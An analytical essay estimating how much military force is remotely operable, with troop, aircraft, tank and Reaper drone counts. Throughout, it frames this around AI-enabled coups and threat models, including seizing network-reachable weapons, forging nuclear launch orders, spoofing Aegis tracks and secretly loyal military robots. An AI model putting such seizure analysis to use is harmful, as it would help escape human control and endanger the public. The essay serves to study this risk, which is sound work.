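# How much of the world's military and police force can be operated remotely

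## What counts as remotely operable force?

Coercive force is whatever a state can use to compel people by violence or the threat of it, including soldiers, police officers, and their rifles, tanks, ships and aircraft. Most of it needs a person on the spot, but a smaller part consists of machines with nobody aboard, whose operators may be in a trench a few kilometres away or on another continent. American forces have worked on pilotless aircraft since 1917, according to *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Gertler, 2012), a survey for the Congressional Research Service. To measure how much force can be operated remotely today, we first have to decide which machines count.

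People ask how much force can be operated remotely because soldiers and police officers can refuse an order. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, which had the power to demand its end. Soldiers landed by helicopter, and some broke windows to get into the main building. Yoon told their commanders to break down the door and pull out the people inside. The lawmakers still voted to end martial law, and it ended about six hours after it began. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it attributed the speed of that vote to citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police (translation from Asia Business Daily, *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*). *Testing Democratic Resilience*, by the Seoul law professor Won (2025), describes troops and police who carried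 out illegal orders half-heartedly, and some who actively resisted.

The members of a tank battalion or a police cordon can refuse orders, which limits how the force can be used. A drone controlled over a network is also limited to some extent, because its remote pilot can decline to fire. But an intruder who took over the link would not need the pilot's consent.

One argument holds that a small group could not seize a country by using AI to take over its networked weapons, because the group would gain only a small fraction of the state's force and the people who crew and carry the rest could still oppose it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Forethought, a research group that works on the effects of advanced AI, takes a similar view of present-day militaries. It says they are already vulnerable to cyberattack, but their systems are not autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to achieve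 a coup. It warns instead about later armies in which machines have replaced soldiers outright.

### Four categories, each inside the last

"Drone" is too loose a word to count with. Four narrower categories work better.

A machine is **uncrewed** if it operates with no person aboard, whether somebody steers it or it follows a program. A one-way attack drone, which flies a long way to a target and explodes there, is uncrewed even if nobody can change its course after launch.

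An uncrewed machine is **remotely operable** if a distant operator can direct it while it acts. The small first-person-view (FPV) drones used in the war in Ukraine qualify because a pilot a few kilometres away steers each one using video from its camera.

A remotely operable machine is **network-reachable** if someone outside the unit that holds it can send it commands over its link. The MQ-72C, a pilotless cargo helicopter that Airbus is testing, meets this definition. Controllers in separate locations operated it during a recent test flight, according to Seapower Magazine's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026).

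The cargo helicopter carries supplies rather than weapons, so it falls outside the innermost category, **armed and network-reachable**. The standard example of that category is the MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone that stays in the air for many hours while its crew flies it by satellite.

Network-reachable weapons are those that can receive a valid command from somewhere else, which is why a break-in would be worth attempting. They are not necessarily connected to the public internet or easy to break into. Military links use encryption, and an intruder might never get through.

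Official definitions do not match these categories, which matters when using official totals. The Pentagon defines an unmanned aircraft as one that carries no human operator and can fly "with or without human remote control", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). This is the uncrewed category, limited to aircraft. NATO's narrower definition covers aircraft that somebody operates remotely "using various levels of automated functions", according to *The Differences Between Unmanned Aircraft, Drones, Cruise Missiles and Hypersonic Vehicles* (Schmidt and Haider, 2021). A drone flying a preset route clearly meets the Pentagon's definition, but it is doubtful that it meets NATO's. Neither definition depends on whether the aircraft is armed, and neither covers ground or sea robots.

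### Hard cases

| Machine | Narrowest category that fits | What would move it |
|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 on a satellite link | Armed and network-reachable | Control only by local radio, from its own airfield |
| FPV drone on a fibre-optic cable | Remotely operable | A connection from the pilot's control set to a wider network |
| One-way attack drone on a preset route | Uncrewed | A link through which an operator picks the target |
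| Automatic ship-defence gun | None: part of a crewed ship | Mounting it on an uncrewed vessel |
| Optionally crewed helicopter | None while a pilot is aboard | Routine flights with an empty cockpit |
| Fly-by-wire fighter with a pilot | None | Conversion with a command link and a computer that can fly the aircraft |

The MQ-9 drone clearly counts as remotely operable, because its pilot can sit thousands of kilometres from the airfield where it is based. People at the airfield still have to arm and launch it, which limits what someone who controlled only its communications link could do.

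A fibre-optic FPV drone is connected to its pilot by a thin glass cable. It uses no radio signal, so an enemy can neither jam the link nor take it over from a distance. Flying it would require the pilot's equipment. Schmidt and Haider draw a roughly similar distinction between large unmanned aircraft, which depend on ground stations, several aircrews and military-grade communications, and small drones, which typically need one person fairly close by with a handheld controller. The distinction is only rough, because whether a drone is network-reachable depends on how a unit has set up its equipment. The same FPV drone would become network-reachable if its control set accepted commands from a pilot in another city.

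One-way attack drones differ in how much an operator can control them after launch. Some let the operator wait and choose among targets, while others fly to a target programmed before launch, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the American usage it describes, "loitering munition" is another name for the whole class, but the term is more useful when kept for weapons that wait over an area or search it before attacking. Before launch, an intruder could change a preprogrammed drone's flight plan on the computer that stores it and send the drone to the wrong place, but a launch crew would still have to fire it.

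Automatic ship-defence guns, such as the American Phalanx, track an incoming missile by radar and fire faster than any sailor could. Nobody sits at the gun, but sailors on the same ship switch its automatic mode on and off, and the gun goes only where they take it. Counting these guns separately from their ships would misleadingly class a large part of the world's surface fleets as robotic.

Optionally crewed aircraft are harder to classify, and they will become more common. In March 2026 the US Army received a Black Hawk helicopter that can fly with pilots, by itself, or under the supervision of a crew on the ground. *US Army soars into future with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes this one helicopter as a testbed for a kit that could go into the Army's whole fleet of hundreds of Black Hawks. *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance*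 (Ryan, 2026) reports that in later flights in Tennessee, an autonomous Black Hawk landed itself and changed missions on remote command.

American civil law already has a rule for these aircraft. It calls an aircraft unmanned only if it operates "without the possibility of direct human intervention from within or on the aircraft". *How Airbus is using Starlink to control pilotless cargo helicopters* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the Airbus helicopter flew five demonstrations for the US Army with a safety pilot who never touched the controls. Under the civil rule, those flights were crewed. That seems right for the question of refusal, because a pilot who can take the controls can also stop the flight. An inventory should therefore list a convertible helicopter as crewed until its owner routinely flies it with no one aboard.

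Fly-by-wire controls alone do not make an aircraft remotely operable. In a fly-by-wire fighter, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. This makes remote flight easier to add later, but provides no way to send commands from outside the aircraft. The Black Hawk conversion took more than replacing the mechanical controls with fly-by-wire. Engineers also installed an autonomy system that can manage a flight from take-off to landing, with provision for a crew to supervise it from a ground station.

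### Missiles

Cruise missiles and artillery shells have nobody aboard, but the Pentagon definition of unmanned aerial vehicles that Gertler quoted in 2012 excludes both, along with ballistic missiles. The shorter 2024 definition has no such exclusion, though it uses the word "aircraft", which would hardly describe a shell. NATO explicitly excludes cruise missiles. Schmidt and Haider, two officers at a NATO-affiliated air power centre, find the distinction between drones and ordnance no longer very useful, since an unmanned aircraft can now be the munition itself.

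A better reason than convention for leaving missiles out is that they are ammunition. A missile in a destroyer's launcher or under a fighter's wing goes nowhere until the crew fires it, and counting it alongside the ship or aircraft would be like counting a rifleman's cartridges as extra soldiers. The rule is awkward in one respect, because it counts a preset one-way attack drone but excludes a cruise missile that does much the same job. Totals are therefore easier to interpret if they show one-way drones separately.

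Counting missiles and shells would greatly increase the uncrewed share of any large arsenal, by number because armies hold so many shells, and by destructive power because nuclear missiles are far more destructive than other weapons. It would increase the remotely operable share much less, because operators can't redirect most missiles after launch. There are exceptions, such as recent versions of the American Tomahawk, which operators can retarget in flight.

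Crews operate land-based nuclear missiles from a distance. The United States keeps 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos, connected by hardened cables to underground control centres where two officers are always on duty, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *LGM-30G Minuteman III*. If a centre loses contact with its missiles, a crew in an aircraft can take over. Only the president can order a launch. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule that order, according to a Congressional Research Service note, although officers must refuse an illegal one.

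Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, sets out what happens next:

1. The president gives a code that proves his identity, and a military command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of reportedly about 150 characters. The message carries the strike plan, the launch time, and codes to authenticate the order and unlock the weapons.
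2. Each launch crew takes a card from a locked safe and compares its codes with those in the message.
3. The crew enters the number of the strike plan, which sets the targets, and unlocks the missiles.
4. At the set time the two officers turn their keys together, which registers as one vote to launch.

Five two-officer crews share control of a squadron of 50 missiles, and votes from two crews are enough to launch all of them. The other three crews, six of the ten officers, could refuse and all 50 missiles would still launch. Nobody can disarm or recall the missiles after launch.

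The missile is uncrewed but not remotely operable in the sense used for drones, and people still have to carry out the command to fire it. An outsider would need to forge a message with valid codes and then have at least two crews act on it. Knight-Boyle warns that the modern replacement for the older command system will be more exposed to cyberattack, since the older system was largely protected by having no internet connection. Crews can limit misuse by refusing only if enough people have to agree to a launch, and the designers deliberately allowed four people to launch.

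### Autonomy and sabotage

Under remote control, a person makes the decision and a machine carries it out somewhere else. Under autonomy, the machine's program determines some or all of what happens after launch. Gertler notes that "drone" once meant an aircraft built to fly autonomously, unlike a remotely piloted vehicle. Common usage has since merged the terms, but the distinction is still useful because more autonomy can reduce the need for remote control. In June 2026, according to the Straits Times opinion article *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), Ukraine hit targets in Mariupol with Hornet drones that locked on and struck without human intervention. A drone that can finish an attack alone depends less on a communications link, so an intruder has less to take over while it is in the air.

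Control over such a weapon shifts to whoever writes its software and chooses its targets. Several of Forethought's scenarios start with military robots that put one leader's orders above the law, or that a developer has secretly made loyal to someone outside the chain of command. A count of remotely operable weapons does not measure this danger, and could even fall as the danger grows.

Disabling a machine is also different from commanding it. A saboteur who wipes a tank's software or jams a drone's radio takes force away from the state without gaining any. A forged order or false radar picture may achieve more, because a deceived crew might act on it, but only until somebody checks. Sabotage and deception can affect much more of a military than remote command can, because most modern warships, tanks and aircraft depend on computers and radios. No outsider can fly the fly-by-wire fighter,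 but corrupted software might ground it and a false message might send its pilot to the wrong place. In Forethought's hacking scenario, the attacker disables some systems and seizes others. The network-reachable share counts only the weapons an attacker might seize, so the losses an attacker could inflict among the rest need a separate estimate.

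## How large is the crewed military force?

The world's regular armed forces have about 20 million people on active duty and about 52,000 aircraft in regular use. The share that can be operated remotely depends heavily on which total it is measured against. For example, 500 armed drones would equal 1 percent of all military aircraft but between 3 and 4 percent of combat aircraft.

Many published figures come from *The Military Balance*, the annual handbook of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). The IISS asks every government for its numbers, but some of the figures it prints are its own estimates (Our World in Data, 2025).

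### Troops

Counts of the world's soldiers differ by more than 7 million, and 20 million is the better figure. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Contemporary Trends in Militarisation* (2024) puts armed forces personnel at just under 28 million in 2019, down from over 30 million in 1995. USAFacts, a nonprofit that compiles government data, gives 20.4 million for 2019. The larger count probably includes paramilitary forces, since the World Bank indicator described by Our World in Data does. Paramilitaries belong with the police, and without them the IISS country figures for 2025 add up to about 20.5 million.

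The US figure is the most reliable. *Surveillance snapshot* (2026), from a US military medical journal, shows about 1.3 million active-duty personnel each year from 2023 to 2025, including the Coast Guard. Congress sets limits on the total every year, and the services have to meet them on 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The IISS gives 2,035,000 active troops for China and 1,264,000 for Russia, as reported in *Ukraine ranks among top 10 armies in world in terms of size* by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET. Britain, a mid-sized military power, has about 141,000.

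Reserves are much harder to compare because some countries count people who train regularly, while others count anyone they could call up. Armenia's 210,000 reservists are mostly former conscripts who served within the past 15 years. The IISS figures for 2025 add up to about 23 million reservists, more than a third of them in Vietnam and South Korea. Counts for the same country can also differ between sources. 24/7 Wall St.'s *These Economic Powers Have the Largest Standing Armies in the World* (2025) lists 924,000 reservists for Britain, about 13 times the IISS figure.

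Most military personnel work in support jobs, such as repairing vehicles, moving supplies, running communications or treating the wounded. Rough estimates put combat troops at about a quarter of a typical armed force and about 17 percent of the American one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics classes 82 percent of American personnel as enlisted and 18 percent as officers, but both groups include people in combat and support jobs.

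USAFacts' *Army Personnel* puts the US Army at 480,000 soldiers in 2017. Applying both percentages to that figure would give 80,000 to 125,000 combat soldiers. The same source puts the world's land forces at 12.7 million in 2019, which would give 2.2 to 3.3 million combat soldiers. These ranges are probably low, because the percentages describe whole armed forces, and air forces and navies need more support staff for each person who fights. The combat soldiers would include tank crews, gunners and others as well as infantry.

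Whether to count support troops depends on the question. Combat soldiers are the closer match for a drone that fires missiles. But when the question is how many people could resist a seizure of power, all 20 million should be counted, because a mechanic can also guard a building with a rifle or keep a tank out of service by refusing to work on it.

### Aircraft

*World Air Forces 2026*, a directory from the aviation news publisher FlightGlobal, lists 52,231 active military aircraft in 161 countries as of October 2025. The United States has 13,033 of them, more than the next five countries combined. Russia has 4,237 and China 3,529. Britain has 676, according to Aero Corner's *The Best Air Forces in the World*, a ranking that uses the same directory.

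It is unclear whether the directory counts drones. FlightGlobal doesn't list them in any fleet or among its exclusions, which are aircraft in storage or undergoing upgrades, VIP transports and research aircraft. Including drones would make little difference to the total. *Weapons and ammunition in circulation*, an undated list by Amnesty International USA, counts 527 heavy uncrewed aircraft in six major powers, based on *The Military Balance*. That is about 2.5 percent of the American, Russian and Chinese fleets in the directory, and twice as many would be about 5 percent. Treating all 52,231 aircraft as crewed is therefore a reasonable approximation.

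Combat aircraft make up roughly a quarter to a third of all military aircraft, so treating every military aircraft as a weapon would be a much bigger mistake. The IISS counts 2,444 combat aircraft in the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps, and almost 3,000 with the National Guard, according to the Russian news site www1.ru's *US outpaces Russia in combat aircraft by almost 2.5 times* (2026). FlightGlobal puts the American share of the world's combat aircraft at 19 percent, which implies a world total of 13,000 to 16,000. The estimate is rough because the two organisations may define combat aircraft differently. www1.ru also gives IISS figures of about 2,118 for China and 1,200 for Russia. Aero Corner counts 158 British fighters.

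The remaining aircraft are mostly helicopters, transports and trainers. The online inventory *Air Forces* lists about 16,500 aircraft among its ten most numerous types. Nearly two-thirds of those are utility helicopters, cargo aircraft and trainers, the most common being the Black Hawk, with almost 4,000. Trainers aren't used to coerce anyone, and a transport helicopter usually matters because of the people it carries, such as the soldiers who landed at South Korea's parliament in 2024.

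Armies use helicopters heavily, so a separate total is useful. The six helicopter types in that top ten total about 10,900 aircraft, so the world has at least that many military helicopters. About 2,200 of those six types are Apaches and Mi-24s, which carry guns and missiles. The marketing firm NeoMam counts 3,898 aircraft in the US Army, most of them helicopters, and 24/7 Wall St. lists 266 helicopters for Britain.

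Some of the year-to-year change in these totals comes from better information. For its 2026 edition, FlightGlobal raised its estimate of China's J-20 stealth fighters from 19 to 250, after several sources indicated that China had built around 300. It also removed all 414 Syrian aircraft after the fall of the Assad government. It still counts Russian bombers that Ukraine damaged with truck-launched drones, because it could not verify individual losses, and warns that its numbers for those types are probably too high.

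### Tanks, other armour and warships

China has the largest tank fleet in the IISS count, with about 4,700. India has 3,700, North Korea 3,500, Russia about 3,460 in service and the United States about 2,640, according to IISS figures reported in www1.ru's *Number of T-90M "Proryv" Tanks in Russian Service Named* (2026). Together, these five countries have about 18,000 tanks. Britain has 227, according to 24/7 Wall St.

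Russia has another 2,100 tanks in storage, and lists disagree partly because only some of them count stored tanks. Voronoi's *The World's Largest Combat Tank Fleets in 2025*, a chart of figures from the website Global Firepower, gives Russia 5,750 tanks, close to the IISS total including stored tanks. It also gives China 6,800 and the United States 4,640, each about 2,000 more than the IISS figure. Defence IQ, an industry information service, once put the world total at 89,619. That estimate is undated and includes more than 21,000 tanks in Russia and neighbouring states, so it is probably far too high today.

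Stored tanks can matter in a long war, but they need repairs and crews before they can be used. By early 2025 Russia had lost more than 4,000 tanks in Ukraine, according to IISS figures reported in European Security & Defence (2025), and was refurbishing old ones to replace them. The institute's director warned that refurbishment and new production could not make up for the losses indefinitely.

Other armoured vehicles are at least as numerous as tanks. In the old Amnesty list, six major powers have 15,426 tanks, 17,816 armoured combat vehicles and 36,621 heavy artillery pieces. The absolute numbers are out of date, but they suggest that tanks make up less than half of an army's heavy weapons.

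Warship totals depend almost entirely on what counts as a warship. Amnesty International USA lists only 269 for the six powers together, while NeoMam gives the United States 470 and China 464. The higher figures evidently include many smaller vessels. *The World's Militaries, Counted*, from MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in fighter jets, uses a narrower definition and gives China more than 370. In the broad counts, Russia has 420 ships, including 83 submarines, according to *Russia Military Forces*, and Britain has 109. Forces News reports that China now has the largest navy by number of ships.

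A simple count also gives an aircraft carrier the same weight as a patrol boat. The Institute for Economics & Peace tries to correct for this by scoring each machine on its type and technology. A carrier gets up to 2,000 points, a nuclear submarine 1,500, a stealth fighter 50 and a slightly older fighter 25. Iran and North Korea, which have large fleets of old aircraft, rank well below where a simple count would place them. The weights are a matter of judgement, though, and it is debatable whether a top-scoring carrier is worth 40 stealth fighters.

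### Readiness

Many machines on the active list cannot be used on a given day because they are waiting for parts or have no trained crew. The US Air Force has fewer fighters than the minimum Congress has set by law, even counting those that are not ready to fly, according to *USAF Fighter Fleet Is Below Congressional Minimum* (D'Urso, 2026).

Low readiness changes the remote share only if drones and crewed machines differ in how often they are fit for use. Suppose drones make up 10 percent of a fleet. If 80 percent of the drones can fly but only 60 percent of the crewed aircraft can, drones make up about 13 percent of the available aircraft. This affects the share less than the choice between counting all aircraft and counting only combat aircraft.

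### How crewed machines depend on networks

Modern tanks, ships and aircraft get orders, target information, navigation signals and maintenance data over networks. An intruder could corrupt any of these, but would still have far less control than someone operating the machine.

In the M1A2 Abrams, the main American tank, the commander has a digital map that shows friendly units and displays orders sent by radio. Satellite signals help locate the tank. Someone who broke into the network might put a friendly platoon in the wrong place on the map or send a false order to advance. The tank would still need its driver to move, its gunner to fire, and a fourth crew member to load each shell by hand. If the map or an order seems wrong, the crew can look outside and call another unit by voice.

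An Arleigh Burke-class destroyer relies on networks far more. Its Aegis combat system combines the ship's own radar data with reports from other ships and aircraft, and some versions can fire at a target that only another radar can detect. Computers also help control the engines and steering, but over networks inside the ship, and the crew of roughly 300 can switch to local controls if those networks fail. The most worrying case is an intruder feeding Aegis a convincing false track while it is set to fire automatically, which might trigger a missile launch. The intruder still could not sail the ship, and the crew could turn the automatic mode off.

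The F-35 fighter is the hardest case because so much of it is software. The Institute for Economics & Peace notes that the F-35 shares and processes data far better than older fighters such as the F-16. F-35s exchange target information in flight, and ground crews load files before take-off that help the jet recognise enemy radars. A separate maintenance network tracks parts and is used to help decide which aircraft are fit to fly. Bad data in these systems could ground a squadron or hide a threat from its pilots.

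The F-35's computer can take the controls for a few seconds to stop the pilot flying into the ground, but nobody outside the aircraft can send it steering commands. The same is true of other piloted fly-by-wire fighters. An attacker would have to write new flight software, install it undetected, and connect it to a radio link that could carry the commands. People on the ground would still have to fuel and arm the jet, and a pilot would have to get it into the air unless the new software could also taxi and take off.

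Much of the world's crewed force is less connected than these three machines. *Air Forces* lists about 1,040 F-35s in service compared with 2,600 F-16s, and an ordinary infantry rifle has no data link.

### The main totals

The table includes only machines in service where the sources list stored ones separately. The warship figures are the least reliable because they come from several compilers who may not count the same vessels.

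| | World | United States | China | Russia | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active troops | About 20 million | 1.3 million | 2.04 million | 1.26 million | 141,000 |
| Combat soldiers in the army (rough) | 2.2–3.3 million | 80,000–125,000 | – | – | – |
| Reserves | About 23 million | 797,000 | 510,000 | 1.5 million | 70,000 |
| All military aircraft | 52,231 | 13,033 | 3,529 | 4,237 | 676 |
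| Combat aircraft | 13,000–16,000 | 2,444–3,000 | 2,118 | 1,200 | 158 |
| Helicopters | At least 10,900 | Most of the Army's 3,898 aircraft | – | – | 266 |
| Tanks | At least 18,000 | 2,640 | 4,700 | 3,460 | 227 |
| Warships, broad count | Over 1,400 in these four navies | 470 | 464 | 420 | 109 |

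## How many large armed drones are there?

The world's armed forces probably have between 1,500 and 3,000 large armed drones in service. American forces fly roughly 300 to 350 of them. The best-documented type is the MQ-9 Reaper. The US Air Force had about 135 Reapers in May 2026 and probably about 120 by August.

A pilot and a sensor operator fly each Reaper, and the sensor operator also guides its weapons. They normally control the entire mission from the continental United States, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026).

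### The Air Force's Reapers

General Atomics built 575 Reapers for American users, according to Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet*. Most no longer fly, and the Air Force's fleet has shrunk by more than half in four years.

| Date | Air Force Reapers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2022 | 351 | Budget forecast |
| October 2024 | 231 | Budget documents |
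| October 2025 | 165 | Budget documents |
| May 2026 | About 135 | Testimony to the Senate |
| August 2026 | About 120 | Estimate: 165 minus 45 reported losses |

The forecast comes from Defense Daily. The next two figures come from *USAF Scrambling To Buy What Few MQ-9 Reapers It Can Find* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). Lieutenant General David Tabor, who oversees Air Force plans and programmes, gave the May figure to a Senate subcommittee.

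The fleet shrank by 66 aircraft between October 2024 and October 2025, before the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. Enemy fire explains only a small part of the decline. Task & Purpose counts seven Reapers shot down in the spring of 2025 by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. Most of the other aircraft must have been retired.

Air Force Times reported that a senator at the May hearing cited a long-standing minimum of 189 Reapers, which put the fleet about 54 short. The Air Force was already 24 short before the war, when it had 165 aircraft. Tabor did not address the minimum directly.

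Published figures for the pre-war Reaper fleet range from 165 to 185. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* gets the higher figure by adding 20 Marine Corps Reapers to the Air Force's 165, and leaves out those that intelligence agencies operate.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senators Want to Build Back MQ-9 Fleet by 2028* gives a third figure of 182 Air Force Reapers in October 2025, with 158 in the active fleet and 24 in the National Guard. That is 17 more than the budget documents show for the same month. The lower number fits the reported losses better. A Congressional Research Service count cited by The Washington Times (2026) put Reaper losses in the Iran war at 28, and 165 minus 28 is 137, almost exactly the number Tabor reported. If the Air Force started with 182, about 19 more aircraft would have had to leave the fleet some other way,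 perhaps through retirement.

In August, three American officials told reporters that the war had destroyed at least 45 Reapers. The Inquirer calls this roughly 25 percent of the fleet, using the total of 185. None of the destroyed aircraft belonged to the Marine Corps, so the Air Force lost closer to 27 percent of its Reapers. It would have had about 120 left, plus any replacements it had bought.

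There seems to be no later count. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still gives 45 and cites the August report. In September the Air Force's chief modernization officer said the service had "plenty of MQ-9As today" but was losing them at a worrying rate, according to Military Times' *US Air Force speeds Reaper successor timeline after Iran losses* (2026). He did not give a new inventory figure.

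### What the fleet can do at once

The Air Force measures the Reaper's output in combat lines, or orbits, which are surveillance positions it keeps filled around the clock for regional commanders. In May, Tabor said the reduced fleet could still provide 56 worldwide.

Each line needs more than one aircraft, because Reapers need time to fly to and from the area, refuel and undergo maintenance. The U.S. Air Force's fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper* gives the price of a system with four aircraft, a ground control station and a satellite link. Four aircraft for each of 56 lines would be 224, close to the fleet of October 2024. With 135 aircraft there are only 2.4 per line, and with 120 only 2.1. The four-aircraft system is a unit of purchase, and a line may need fewer, so the Air Force may have had some aircraft to spare. It must have far fewer spare aircraft now for training and repairs.

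A Reaper can fly for more than 24 hours. If it flies for 24 and spends four of them travelling, it has 20 hours over the target area. Keeping one aircraft in place all day then takes an average of 1.2 aircraft in the air, so 56 lines would take roughly 67, or half of the May fleet. Of these, 56 would be on station around the world and 11 would be travelling there or back.

Each Reaper can carry up to eight Hellfires, which are laser-guided missiles able to destroy a tank or other vehicle. It can also carry guided bombs, within a total payload of 1,700 kilograms. If all 56 aircraft on station carried only Hellfires, they would have 448. Even the whole May fleet, armed the same way, would have no more than 1,080. An aircraft that has fired its missiles must return to an airfield for more.

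The actual number of missiles in the air is probably well below 448. The Air Force describes the Reaper as primarily an intelligence aircraft that attacks targets as a secondary task, and many flights don't need a full load. But counting missiles understates what a Reaper can contribute to an attack, because it can also follow a vehicle for hours and mark it with a laser so that another aircraft's weapon can hit it. Marking a target for another aircraft requires the cooperation of whoever is flying that aircraft.

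### Other American fleets

The Marine Corps has 20 Reapers, which operate mainly in Asia and the Pacific. It received the last one in June 2025, according to NAVAIR, the US Navy's aircraft procurement command. Air Force Special Operations Command had 50 Reapers in January 2025, which are already counted in the Air Force total.

The Army flies the MQ-1C Gray Eagle, a smaller relative of the Reaper that can carry four Hellfires. It bought roughly 200, and perhaps 150 to 200 remain. The Congressional Research Service also lists three "MQ-1s" lost in the Iran war. MQ-1 is the designation of the older Predator, which the Air Force has retired, giving 20 to the Navy and stripping more than 50 for Reaper parts. Trevithick and Altman think the first of the three lost drones, shot down in May, was probably a Gray Eagle.

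The American total is about 290 to 355 armed drones, excluding two other groups of users that make little difference to the estimate. The Department of Homeland Security flies a few unarmed, network-reachable aircraft of the Reaper family for surveillance. Intelligence agencies also have some, but do not publish how many.

### The world stock

There is no public register of large armed drones, and many governments do not disclose how many they have. The figures below for other countries are rough estimates, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of two. They are based on what is broadly known about production and exports, and allow for crashes, combat losses and retirements.

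| Type and user | Built, bought or ordered | Probably in service |
|---|---|---|
| Reaper and Gray Eagle, US forces | 575 Reapers for all US users; about 200 Gray Eagles | 290–355 |
| Reaper family, other countries | Small fleets of the older model; 100 of the newer MQ-9B on order | 30–60 |
| Turkish TB2, Akinci and Anka | Well over 500 TB2s; far fewer of the others | 600–950 |
| Chinese Wing Loong, CH series and related types | Nearly 300 exported by the early 2020s; China's own purchases unpublished | 400–900 |
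| Israeli Hermes and Heron types, armed | Unpublished | 100–200 |
| Iranian Mohajer-6, Shahed-129 and others | Unpublished | 50–250 |
| Russian Orion, Forpost-R and others | Unpublished | 50–150 |
| **Total** | | **About 1,500–2,900** |

The number of drones delivered can be much larger than the number still in service. Of the 575 Reapers built for American users, the Air Force and Marine Corps now have about 140 to 155, or roughly a quarter. Some of the others belong to civilian agencies, but most have crashed, been shot down or been retired. A larger share of Turkish-made armed drones should still be in service, because most were built in the past several years. But Ukraine, Libya and other users have lost dozens of TB2s.

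Orders are an even weaker guide to how many large armed drones exist. General Atomics says ten countries have ordered 100 MQ-9Bs, the larger successor to the original Reaper. In March 2025 the US State Department approved a possible sale of MQ-9Bs to Qatar for an estimated $1.96 billion, according to *Press and Media*, a list published by the Pentagon's arms-sales agency, DSCA. After approval, the buyer still has to sign a contract and wait for the aircraft. Some countries also buy Reaper-family drones only for surveillance.

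The size of China's own fleet is the biggest uncertainty. Chinese forces display several armed types at parades and exercises, but that reveals little about how many they have bought. The table's estimate includes 200 to 600 in Chinese service, with the rest of the row in other countries. Amnesty International USA's older count of 527 heavy drones in six major powers fits the low end of these estimates better than the high end, but it probably leaves out many Chinese aircraft.

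The total also depends on whether the TB2 counts as large. It can stay up for about a day, but it carries only four small guided weapons and weighs less than a sixth as much as a Reaper at take-off. The standard version uses a radio link with a range of a few hundred kilometres at most, so its crew has to be in the same region. Many Iranian and Russian types have the same limit. Leaving out drones with this limit would reduce the world total to between 1,000 and 1,800 drones that crews can fly by satellite. An outsider might still be able to command a TB2 if its ground station were connected to a wider network.

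Dozens of countries own these drones, but only a few have hundreds. A typical owner has perhaps 5 to 30 and could keep only a handful in the air at once.

### Why air defences destroy so many

The Reaper is easy to shoot down. It has a 20-metre wingspan and a single 900-horsepower propeller engine, and it cruises at roughly a third of an airliner's speed. It circles the same area for hours, often at low altitude, which gives a missile crew plenty of time to find it and fire. Unlike a fighter jet, it can't turn hard or accelerate well to evade a missile, and its crew sees the surroundings through cameras, with a delay while the signal travels by satellite.

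General Atomics designed the MQ-9 Reaper for places where the enemy could not shoot back effectively. Air & Space Forces Magazine's almanac entry, *MQ-9 Reaper*, gives the aircraft's main task as destroying targets in "permissive environments". Afghanistan, where the Taliban had few weapons that could reach the aircraft, fits that description much better than Iran does.

General Atomics sells equipment that would protect the Reaper better. Its pods release flares to draw off heat-seeking missiles and metal strips to confuse radar, and its transmitters jam or deceive radar. Houston Cantwell, a retired general who oversaw Reaper crews, told Task & Purpose that nobody thought the pods were worth the money before the Iran war. The pods might save some aircraft, but they would not make the Reaper fast or hard to see.

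Some Reapers were lost to causes other than missiles. An official told the Inquirer that an unspecified number of the 45 crashed after their communications links failed. Task & Purpose found another 12 lost in accidents outside combat since 2021, some through mechanical failure and others through pilot error. One of them lost its propeller over the Mediterranean in 2024.

These losses are hard to compare with those of crewed aircraft. The Congressional Research Service lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged in the Iran war, 49 of them uncrewed. Only 14 of the 32 crewed aircraft were destroyed, and according to the list, enemy fire brought down just three of those: an F-15E, an A-10 and an Apache helicopter. Friendly fire destroyed three more F-15Es, American forces destroyed six of their own aircraft during rescue operations, and the other two crashed.

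That contrast partly reflects how commanders use the Reaper. It was by far the most widely used American aircraft in attacks on Iranian targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and commanders could keep it in areas they considered too dangerous for a pilot. Cantwell prefers to risk drones because rescuing a downed crew can require dozens of other aircraft. We can't say how much more vulnerable a Reaper is without knowing how many hours each type of aircraft flew within range of Iranian missiles.

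Iran destroyed a quarter of the Reaper fleet in under six months while under heavy attack from the air, and an intact modern military could probably do so faster. Anyone who gained control of a state's Reapers would face the same problem if that state's air-defence crews opposed them. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy, called the Reaper "completely non-survivable" in the Middle East, according to The Washington Times. That is too strong, because the aircraft was used heavily throughout the war.

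### Why the fleet shrank as demand rose

The Air Force decided to stop buying Reapers well before it lost many in combat. In its budget request for fiscal year 2021, it cancelled the 31 aircraft it had planned to buy through 2024 and asked for about $172 million to begin closing the production line, according to Air Force Times' *Get ready for another fight over the future of the MQ-9 Reaper* (2021). Officials wanted to prepare for a possible war with Russia or China, where they expected a slow drone to be of little use.

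Congress and regional commanders both disagreed. Congress provided $286 million for 16 more Reapers that year, and a senior member of the House panel that writes the defence budget said in 2021 that almost every combatant command wanted more access to the aircraft. In *Reimagining the MQ-9 Reaper* (2021), retired general Lawrence Stutzriem argued for giving the Reaper new tasks it could do safely, such as watching the Arctic and helping to detect cruise missiles, which would leave more advanced aircraft free for dangerous airspace.

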